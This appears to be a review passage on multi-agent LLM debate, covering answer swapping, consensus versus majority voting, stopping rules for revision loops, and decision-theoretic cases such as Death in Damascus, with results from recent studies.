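Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that almost all multi-agent debate systems cap the number of rounds to avoid infinite loops.

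A debate reaches agreement when all the agents give the same answer, and it is stable when the agents stop changing their answers. If two agents stick to different answers, the debate is stable but they don't agree. Agents can also agree on a wrong answer and keep it, so neither agreement nor stability implies correctness.

### Swapping answers

Suppose two agents are advising on the database move. The first proposes plan A and the second plan B, and each finds the other's argument convincing.

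| Round | Both update at once | They take turns, second agent first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B | A, B |
| 1 | B, A | A, A |
| 2 | A, B | A, A |
| 3 | B, A | A, A |

Taking turns ends the swap, as in the earlier yes/no example. The plan the models then agree on depends only on which model moved first, not on which plan is better.

Young's result implies that agents also stop swapping answers if each sometimes keeps its own, but this can be slow. If each switches independently with probability s, they reach agreement when exactly one switches, which has probability 2s(1 − s) per round. At s = 0.5 that is 50 per cent, but at s = 0.9 it is only 18 per cent, and they swap in 81 per cent of rounds. Taking turns stops helping if one agent has instructions to oppose whatever the other proposes, because the two are then playing matching pennies.

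*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the swapping pattern "answer exchange" and distinguishes it from "persistent deadlock", in which both agents keep their different answers. The system ends a two-agent debate when either pattern occurs in two consecutive rounds. Two agents that disagreed and then chose between their answers by coin toss each round would swap in both of the next two rounds one time in 16, so a short run of swaps may be noise.

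The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) found simultaneous exchange in 47 per cent of the work it covers. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared simultaneous exchange with taking turns by having pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. With simultaneous exchange, 9 to 17 per cent of debates failed to reach agreement within four rounds.

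The models agreed much more often when they took turns, but the effect depended on which one spoke first. GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90 per cent of debates when Claude 3.7 Sonnet spoke first, but Claude agreed immediately in only 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 did. The two models had agreed 66 per cent of the time when they answered independently, so seeing GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to agree with it.

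GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1 per cent of the simultaneous debates, but it appeared to follow other models when they took turns. Each verdict already given in the round made the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing the same one about nine times as high.

More frequent verdict changes didn't necessarily lead to more agreement. When the instructions gave consensus the same weight as correctness, all three models in the study changed their verdicts more often, but the rate of agreement did not rise. Llama 3.1 8B, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested separately, changed its verdict more than any other model and most often failed to reach agreement. Models swapping verdicts could explain this, but so could sampling noise. Since these disputes have no answer key, the experiment can't show which procedure gives better verdicts.

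### How long agreement lasts

In longer debates on questions with fixed options, most groups settle. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested three small open models, running twelve-round debates among three copies of each. As a control, the same agents reconsidered their answers for twelve rounds without seeing each other's. By the last round, 94 to 99 per cent of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent in the control. Few debating agents were still changing their answers.

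The debates improved correctness much less. For two of the models, the majority answer after three rounds was right about one percentage point more often than the initial vote, and the gain for the third was inconclusive. Unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common than in the control.

Agreement among agents that have read each other's answers is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. Batra and colleagues measured this with

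effective number of voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question. If they make mistakes independently, ρ is 0 and they count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. After twelve rounds, the debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, and the agents in the control as 1.70 to 2.10.

The agents' written arguments are a poor guide to why they changed their answers, because many were written after the agent had already decided. Batra and colleagues had agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49 to 65 per cent already gave the new one at this point, compared with 13 to 35 per cent in the control.

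Presenting another agent's message to a model as its own earlier answer, without changing the text, also raised the odds that it would choose that answer over the alternative by a factor of between 2 and 4. This is further evidence that models don't rate an answer lower because it is their own.

*Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early agreement lasts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B judged whether a passage supported the answer to a question, one starting from "relevant" and the other from "not relevant". The researchers took 651 cases in which the copies agreed in the first round and had both copies continue to round five. They still agreed in 96.5 per cent of cases in round two and 96.0 per cent in round five. These figures count any agreement, so they would include cases where both copies had switched to the other answer.

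The rate of false agreement fell from 5.0 per cent in round one to 3.9 per cent in round two, then rose to 5.1 per cent by round five. Ban and colleagues explain that the second round corrects easy mistakes once the agents can see the opposing arguments, while further rounds push the remaining ambiguous cases towards a wrong verdict of "not relevant". The agents did miss more relevant passages in later rounds. The explanation is plausible, but the rise amounts to only seven or eight cases, so it is safer to conclude that the three extra rounds brought no improvement.

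### Why debate may not beat a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation for the small gains. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with probability proportional to its count. When an agent hears an answer, it adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose the right answer has a count of a out of a total of S, so that the agent's belief in it is p = a/S. The agent now hears n answers, including its own. If the agents it hears are on average as likely to be right as it is, it can expect np of these answers to be right. Its expected new belief is

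(a + np) / (S + n) = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

The expected belief is therefore the same after every round, which makes the belief a martingale. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for wrong ones has a belief of 0.6. If four of five answers are right, its belief rises to 0.7, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. The belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but its average across debates stays at 0.6.

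In this model, the beliefs still settle because the total count grows and each new round moves them less. Where they settle depends partly on luck in the early rounds, so the model predicts stability without any gain in correctness.

A vote, by contrast, improves on a single agent. If five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time on a yes/no question, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If a debate first made them unanimous but left each one right 60 per cent of the time, the vote would also be right only 60 per cent of the time, so they would lose the benefit of voting.

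Choi and colleagues compared the two methods using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The last column gives the best average among nine debate set-ups, which differed in the number of rounds and in which answers each copy was shown.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Best debate set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

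Some results behind the averages don't fit the theory. In arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81 per cent of the time and a vote was right 99 per cent of the time, but after three rounds of debate in which every agent saw all the others' responses, the group was right only 67 per cent of the time. If belief in the right answer stayed the same on average, debate should not have done so much worse than one agent. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) likewise found that agents changed from right to wrong answers during debate more often than the reverse. On medical and common-sense questions, however, some of Qwen's debates did slightly better than its vote.

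### When debate does help

The result of Choi and colleagues depends on three main assumptions:

- agents count answers and take no account of the reasons for them;
- every answer they hear has the same weight, right or wrong;
- the agents an agent hears are on average as likely to be right as it is.

Debate can improve on agents' starting beliefs if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that this happens when agents weight answers by a stated confidence that tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that, in theory, training can have the same effect if it makes an agent's private criticism of the debate favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the neutral result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats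 a majority vote. The theorems don't conflict, because they start from different assumptions about how agents learn from each other.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debates toward correct answers. When a program that knew the answers stopped agents from abandoning right ones, Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82 and 84 per cent. They also tested rules that didn't require knowing the answers, in which agents either kept any answer that matched the previous majority or adopted the majority answer 30 per cent of the time. These rules improved debate, but the best average accuracy, 76.3 per cent, was still just below that of a plain vote.

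A debate can beat a vote only where the vote is wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide those questions into ones where at least one agent had the right answer at the start and ones where none did. They call the share of the first kind "recoverable headroom", H. The gain over the vote is then

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L.

R is the share of the headroom, H, that the debate recovers. N is the share of questions for which no agent had the right answer, and I is the share of those that the debate still gets right. V is the share of questions that the vote got right, and L is the share of those that the debate gets wrong. If H is 10 per cent and R is 50 per cent, the debate gains 5 points. If V is 70 per cent and L is 10 per cent, the debate loses 7 points.

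Zhao and colleagues found that debate gave Qwen2.5-3B little gain over voting but helped the newer Qwen3-4B. With equal numbers of responses, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8 per cent accuracy with debate and 71.6 per cent with voting. Of this 3.2-point difference, 2.5 points come from one of the eight question sets, which has 60 questions about morality. Accuracy on that set was 50 per cent with debate and 30 per cent with voting.

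Debate also takes more computation. Liu and colleagues tested two larger models on six sets of questions. Standard debate scored higher than a vote among independent answers, by 0.6 points for one model and 0.9 for the other, but used more than four times as much text.

### Similar committees, different decisions

A committee could reach a settled decision every time it met, but a different one each time. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) looked for this in committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. The study used 12 scenarios, each with three options. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

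The first experiment ran a committee of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on one graphics processor with fixed settings, so that an exact rerun reproduced every word. The researchers gave the committee 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings and nine changes of formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts and options.

Let p_i(t) be the committee's average preferences in run i after round t. The distance between runs is

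D(t) = the average of ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖ over all pairs of runs.

The measure of instability, λ, is the slope of log D(t) from round 3 to round 20. A positive λ means the runs are moving apart. It was positive in nearly all scenarios, and rewording often changed the final decision. When the agents judged each scenario once without discussion, rewording usually changed the decision less often, so the discussion seems to have amplified small initial differences.

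A second experiment ran each scenario repeatedly, with identical wording, on commercial models at temperature 0. These are the results for one health scenario, with the growth in distance calculated from λ.

| Committee | λ | Growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Five models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
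| Five models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles increased divergence when all the agents were copies of one model, but reduced it when the models differed. The Chair, whose job was to draw the discussion together, had the largest effect of any role. Removing the Chair's instructions lowered λ in all five scenarios tested, though the evidence was strong in only two. Shortening the agents' memory from the last 15 arguments to the last three lowered λ in all four scenarios tested. This fits Kaplanski's finding that inserted text had more lasting effects on loops that kept their full history.

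A positive λ in the second experiment is weaker evidence of amplification than it seems. Commercial models retain some randomness at temperature 0, so every round adds new noise. If each committee's preferences simply took a random step of the same average size every round, D(t) would grow like √t. Fitting the slope to that curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives a λ of about 0.05 without any amplification. Only the committee of five models without roles has a λ clearly above that value. Shimao and colleagues regard the first experiment as the better test of amplification.

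λ can also be positive when no committee keeps changing its mind. Suppose one committee starts with 51 per cent support for an option and another with 49 per cent, and each moves steadily towards its own majority's view. The distance between them grows in every round, although neither reverses direction. The same happens in Skyrms's Nice Demon, where a deliberator can settle firmly on either act depending on where she starts. Decision instability would require a committee's support for an option to make that option look worse to it, and comparing runs can't detect that.

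### Opinions in a population of models

In larger groups, the result also depends on who talks to whom. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, simulated networks of 100 agents discussing whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Each agent started at either "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree" on a seven-point scale. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour. A program then moved the agent's opinion one step towards the neighbour's if the agent accepted the argument, or one step away if it rejected it.

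When a population of Llama 3.2 3B agents started in two equal camps with many links between them, it shifted within about 20 rounds to "agree" and "mildly agree". The shift was slower when agents were linked mainly to their own camp. A population of Gemma 3 4B agents stayed split almost exactly in half, regardless of the network, because the agents hardly responded to each other.

Gemma's opinions did move when each agent also learned how its neighbours' opinions were distributed. Llama's moved further with this information. In one set of runs, 70 per cent of the Llama agents started out strongly disagreeing and every link connected agents from different camps, yet about 90 per cent ended at "agree".

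Following the majority can't explain that result, since the majority started on the other side. The arguments for "same ship" may persuade Llama more, or Llama may tend to agree with whatever statement it receives. Reversing the statement would help separate these explanations. Cau and colleagues did this in an earlier study and report that the effect depended heavily on the model.

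## Stopping rules, and what to do when no choice is stable

Most experimenters end a revision loop or debate after a fixed number of rounds. Other rules end it when the text stops changing, when the agents agree, when the evidence is strong enough, or when another round isn't worth the extra computation. The table applies each rule to a system that keeps alternating between plans A and B.

| Rule | Stops when | Result with endless alternation |
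|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | The count runs out | Delivers whichever plan came last |
| No further change | A round leaves the choice almost the same | Never stops |
| Consensus | All agents give the same answer | Never stops if two agents keep swapping plans |
| Sufficient evidence | The evidence passes a threshold | May stop with a finding of no consensus |
| Expected gain below cost | Another round isn't worth its price | Never stops if every switch looks worthwhile |

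### Caps and repetition

A cap on rounds guarantees an end if it covers the whole loop, but it can't detect whether the choice has settled. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. None of these had a firm limit on the whole loop, although the popular toolkits for building agents supply such limits. In 26 cases, stopping depended on the model's own output. One NVIDIA assistant responded to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, with no limit on retries. A loop may also fail to end if it relies on the model to declare itself finished, which GPT-4o rarely did when editing its own prompt.

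A limit can also be set in the wrong place. A cap on the number of turns in one conversation doesn't stop an outer loop that keeps restarting the conversation.

Because an agent can waste many rounds before reaching a cap, some engineers also check for repetition. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps fingerprints of its last 20 tool calls, which catches a stuck loop within three repetitions. Its developers added the check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter rule that flags any action that recurs within a set number of steps. This catches an agent going back and forth between two actions, but it would also flag an agent that sensibly reruns the same tests after each change to its code.

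*TIDE* (2026) compares states of the environment to detect cycles and loops. If the database agent goes from state A to state B and back to A, it has completed a cycle. It is in a loop only if it immediately repeats the same cycle. In the sequence A, B, A, B, A, two of the four actions belong to a loop, so the "loop ratio" is 50 per cent.

### No further change

A stability check, such as the edit-distance threshold that Wu and colleagues suggest for writing tools, prevents needless polishing but does not show whether the result is right. *SMADE-IE* (2026), a debate system for extracting information from text, stops when one answer is very probably better than the alternatives or when the probabilities have almost stopped changing. The second condition, a stability check, is useful when the answers are so similar that more debate would hardly separate them. An operator should know which condition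 ended a debate, because the first indicates a clear winner and the second may indicate a near-tie.

### Consensus on a wrong answer

Agreement is a common reason to end a debate early, and *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the agreed answer is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B answered ten-option exam questions over four rounds, working independently in the first. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and 469 of those debates (23.9 per cent) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Counting the questions on which the models agreed on a wrong answer from the start, 586 unanimous answers were wrong, about one in seven.

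The researchers' remedy uses conformal prediction, a method for producing sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability.

1. Each model gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them.
2. Using questions with known answers, the system finds the cut-off that the right answer's average probability reaches in about 95 per cent of cases.
3. For a new question, it keeps every option that reaches the cut-off.
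4. If exactly one option remains, the system may accept it. If several remain, a person chooses from the shortlist, and if none do, a person reviews the whole question.

In mathematics, the probability cut-off after the last round was 0.26, so a rival answer needed more than a quarter to stay on the shortlist. In law, the cut-off was 0.003, because the models sometimes gave the right answer almost no probability. The average law shortlist therefore contained about seven of the ten options.

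After the last round, the method flagged 81.9 per cent of the 586 wrong unanimous answers, or about 480, by leaving more than one option. It also flagged 31.9 per cent of the correct ones. About 70 per cent of the flagged unanimous answers were therefore correct. In mathematics, where the method accepted nearly everything, it flagged only 4 of 35 errors.

When the system accepted the first single answer to appear in any round, it left about 37 per cent of all questions undecided, from 2 per cent in mathematics to 94 per cent in law. It accepted only about 30 law answers before the last round, and 90 per cent of them were correct, compared with 68 per cent when the system stopped at consensus.

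The 95 per cent guarantee covers the shortlist at a round fixed in advance, but not the policy of stopping at the first single answer, which gives the system several chances to accept an answer by luck. Under that policy, some errors that the method flagged after the last round might have been accepted in an earlier one. A simpler rule that accepted an answer only if its average probability was at least 95 per cent caught 79.4 per cent of the wrong unanimous answers. The conformal method's main advantages are therefore its guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer.

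*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses e-processes, a statistical tool that allows for repeated checks. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets against a hypothesis at each step. If the hypothesis is true and the bets are fair, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever exceeds 20 units is at most 5 per cent, however often someone checks. The paper applies the method to a single model's chain of reasoning, so debates would need their own version.

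*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, from several of the same researchers, in which the operator sets a limit on how often the system may act on a wrong answer. The system compares the current debate with similar past ones and acts only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is high enough. On one set of hard reasoning questions, it acted on 84 per cent and was right on 96 per cent of those. When it stopped at consensus instead, it acted on 98 per cent and was right on 92 per cent of those. The cautious estimates therefore improved accuracy, but the limit was too loose to offer any protection. It was set at 33 per cent wrong actions, and acting on every answer after the last round would have been wrong only about 8 per cent of the time.

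### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, decides between two hypotheses by collecting observations until the evidence is strong enough. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied it to debates. After each round, a judge model gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents agree. Let f₁(s) be the probability density of that score when the agents have converged, and f₀(s) the density when they haven't. The running total of evidence is

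Λ = Σ log[f₁(s) / f₀(s)],

where the sum runs over the rounds so far. If α is the acceptable chance of wrongly declaring convergence and β the acceptable chance of wrongly denying it, the debate stops when Λ rises to log((1 − β)/α) or falls to log(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates at 5 per cent, the thresholds are ±log 19, or about ±2.94. The test therefore stops when the scores are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

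In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once with a finding of consensus. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, which ends it with a finding of no consensus. A score of 0.65 adds only about 1.50, so two such rounds are needed to reach the upper threshold.

Morandi then tested the method with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 200 school mathematics problems and 200 multiple-choice exam questions. In these experiments, f₁ and f₀ described debates that ended in right and wrong answers, respectively, so the method tested for convergence on a right answer.

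| | Vote, no debate | Five rounds | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Mathematics: model calls per question | 3 | 15 | 4.1 |
| Exam questions: accuracy | 94.4% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Exam questions: model calls per question | 3 | 15 | 32 |

On the exam questions, 99.5 per cent of debates ran to the eight-round cap. The judge's average score was 0.93 for debates that ended in a right answer and 0.95 for those that ended in a wrong one, so the scores gave the test almost no evidence to accumulate. Morandi treats this as a useful warning about the judge, but it was already available from the 40 debates used to set up the test, before the system made 32 calls on each question.

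The mathematics result looks better, but a vote without debate used even less compute and was no less accurate. The set-up of the mathematics experiment is also doubtful. If 99 per cent of debates end correctly, 40 debates should include fewer than one wrong result on average, so Morandi must have estimated what wrong debates look like from very few cases.

Wald's guarantees also assume that each round provides independent evidence. A debate in which nothing new happens may receive the same score twice, and the test then counts the same evidence twice. In Morandi's simulations, strong correlation between rounds raised the error rates from under 2 per cent to about 7 per cent, above the 5 per cent target.

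A debate needs a sound way to choose its answer, even if it stops at the right time. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide when to stop the debate and to pick the answer. On school mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 83.8 per cent when the moderator did both, 79.4 per cent when it only stopped the debate and a majority vote picked the answer, and 81.8 per cent when it only picked the answer after three rounds.

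### Expected gain below cost

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, each round costs 0.03, and successive rounds add 0.05, 0.035 and 0.0245 to accuracy, as in the worked example of the two-rate model. After costs, the first round gains 0.02 and the second gains 0.005, but the third would lose 0.0055, so the loop should stop after two. Looking one round ahead is enough here because the gains keep shrinking. If the first round added 0.02 and the second 0.08, the same rule would stop the loop before the first round and miss a net gain of 0.04 over the two rounds.

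Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, derive a more general rule for loops in which a program scores every draft. If x is the best score so far, the value of being in round k is

V(k, x) = max{bx, −c + E[V(k + 1, x′)]},

where b is the worth of a perfect score, c is the cost of a round, and x′ is the best score after the next round. The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of continuing. Under assumptions that fit their data, including diminishing returns, they prove that the best policy is to stop once x reaches a single threshold, which is the same in every round.

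They tested this on 50 programming tasks, with a score that combined passing the tests, speed and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. The threshold did better than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four values of b.

The loop in these tests always kept its best draft, which also makes a cycle harmless. If the loop alternates between two drafts, it can return the higher-scoring one whenever it stops. This works only if a draft's score doesn't depend on which draft is current.

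The man in Damascus has no such score. With a book that is right 90 per cent of the time, he expects to gain 8 units by switching cities, but after each switch he faces the same prospect again. If he weighs that expected gain against what he loses by going another round, he will keep switching for as long as each round loses him less than 8 units.

### Four ways out of a cycle

When a system keeps switching between options, its operator can have it randomise, commit to one option, consult outside evidence or a person, or update more slowly. The table compares these responses for two problems. In the first, plan A is worth 10 points and plan B 8, but the database agent's critic deducts 3 from whichever plan is current. In the second, the man in Damascus values survival at 10, and the book is right 90 per cent of the time.

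| Way out | Value for the database agent | Value for the man in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise with a fair coin | 9 on average | 5, or 0 if Death punishes randomising |
| Commit to one option | 10 or 8 | 1 |
| Bring in decisive evidence | 10, less its cost | Up to 10, less its cost |
| Update slowly, then pick | 10, if it picks the plan it leans towards | 5, or 1 if Death can predict the pick |

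Randomising helps when a predictor drives the cycle and can't foresee the draw. If the predictor punishes randomising, as in Weirich's version of the story, tossing a coin is worse than picking either city. The database agent faces no predictor, so a coin toss would lose it 1 unit on average with no benefit. A language model would need an external random-number generator, since models randomise poorly without one.

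Charging a fee for the coin creates another difficulty. In the man's problem, evidential decision theory recommends paying up to 4 units to toss it, because tossing is worth 5 and going directly to either city is worth 1. *Dicing with death*, which discusses an argument by Arif Ahmed, explains why a causal decision theorist may refuse to pay. Once he expects to toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks just as safe and avoids the fee. An operator who wants an agent to pay for randomisation may therefore have to stop it from reconsidering that choice.

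Committing in advance prevents such reviews, but it also means ignoring any information that arrives later. It works well when the options are nearly tied or when later criticisms would add nothing new. The man facing Death would stop wavering if he committed, but he would have a 10 per cent chance of survival, because Death can predict a commitment too. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an agent that commits to taking one box before the prediction is made will probably get the million.

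*Cheating Death in Damascus* proposes functional decision theory, which can have a similar effect without a prior commitment. The agent considers which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that a predictor may run or model the same procedure. If the journey to Aleppo subtracts 2 units of value and Death models the man's procedure with 90 per cent accuracy, the output "stay" is worth 1 and "go" is worth −1. The man stays, and thinking about Death's forecast gives him no reason to change his mind. A causal decision theorist would object that the entry is already in the book and the man can do nothing now to change it.

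An agent can also commit partially by switching only when the other plan looks better by a set margin. When the database agent holds plan A, its critic makes B look 1 point better, and when it holds plan B, A looks 5 points better. With any margin between 1 and 5, the agent settles on plan A whichever plan it starts with. In Damascus, the other city always looks 8 units better, so a margin large enough to stop the man from switching would keep him at his first choice.

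Outside evidence can break a cycle if it concerns what determines the payoffs. The database agent could rehearse the overnight move on a copy of the data, and the result wouldn't depend on which plan was current. The man would need to see the appointment book, and Death might have taken that into account. More evidence about his own leanings would only continue the cycle. A person with authority over the loop can also settle the choice, but this takes time, and in the conformal experiment a person would have had to decide nearly every law question.

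A slower update works when the cycle comes from overshooting and the loop can store how strongly it leans towards a plan as well as the plan itself. If the critic's deduction grew in proportion to the database agent's leaning, up to 3 points, the agent would settle at an 83 per cent leaning towards plan A. The man would settle at 50 per cent, the philosophers' equilibrium, and would still have to pick a city. Slower updates also take more rounds, and an operator who sees the loop settle may never learn that its critic was biased.

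### A protocol that guarantees a result and records dissent

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, March 2026) presents a protocol that always ends with a decision and a record of disagreement. It uses four agents. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer looks for new options, the Challenger looks for weaknesses, and the Integrator combines the results.

1. Each agent makes its proposals privately, and the system merges similar ones into at most five options.
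2. The agents challenge and revise the options, then score up to three finalists.
3. The discussion ends if one finalist leads by a set margin, has majority support, or faces no fatal objection. Otherwise the agents return to step 2.
4. If there is still no winner after two rounds, the system picks the finalist that wins the most pairwise comparisons. Further tie-breaking rules follow, and if necessary the Integrator chooses between the top two.

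The agents can't add new options in the last round, so the list can't keep growing. The final record includes the chosen option, the unresolved objections, a minority report, the next steps, and the conditions for reopening the decision. These conditions let agents commit to a choice while still responding to outside evidence. For example, the database agent could commit to plan A and reconsider only if a rehearsal failed.

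Prakash tested the protocol on 45 tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. Every session finished, but 51 per cent needed the forced choice in step 4. A judge model gave the protocol's results an average of 8.24 out of 10, compared with 7.75 for free debate and 8.84 for a single agent. The protocol used about 62 times as much text as the single agent.

It did best on five tasks that required combining information held by different participants, scoring 9.56 against the single agent's 9.25. On five routine tasks it scored only 5.39, against the single agent's 7.88. The agents had invented disagreements about simple questions, so the minority reports in 98 per cent of sessions are weak evidence of real dissent. Prakash promises only that the process will end and leave a record, not that it will find the truth or the best option. The experiment didn't test whether the reopening conditions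 would prevent needless reconsideration later.

### Is stopping in mid-cycle a decision?

A cap or a forced choice can end a loop just before the next round would have reversed the result. One view is that this stops the loop without settling which choice is better. For example, the cap determined which plan the database agent delivered, and the agent's reasons don't explain why it delivered that plan rather than another. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) similarly complains that Egan requires agents to make binding choices before they have processed all the available information. An agent stopped mid-cycle hasn't yet taken account of what its latest choice reveals.

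The other answer, which fits Armendt's position, is that an agent decides whenever it acts on its current beliefs, even if the moment is arbitrary. An agent that waits for a stable choice might wait forever. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* calls the right response to pure decision instability an open problem.

The better answer depends on why the loop is cycling. At the man's equilibrium, the two cities are equally good, so he loses nothing by picking one arbitrarily, and if he understands this, he has a reason to stop deliberating. The database agent's plans, however, differ in value by 2 units, and the agent keeps switching only because its critic is biased. If a cap on revisions happens to stop the agent at plan B, the operator gets the worse plan for no reason, and calling it the agent's considered decision would be misleading.

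Even a reasonable choice can lead to mistakes if the agent doesn't update its beliefs afterwards. The LessWrong page *Death in Damascus* describes a case in which the man can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. While he thinks he has an even chance of surviving, the ticket seems worth $5.50, so he buys it as he chooses his city. If Death is almost always right, the man can then infer from his choice that the ticket is nearly worthless, and he sells it back for a cent. He could have avoided the loss by choosing his city first, updating his beliefs, and then considering the ticket.
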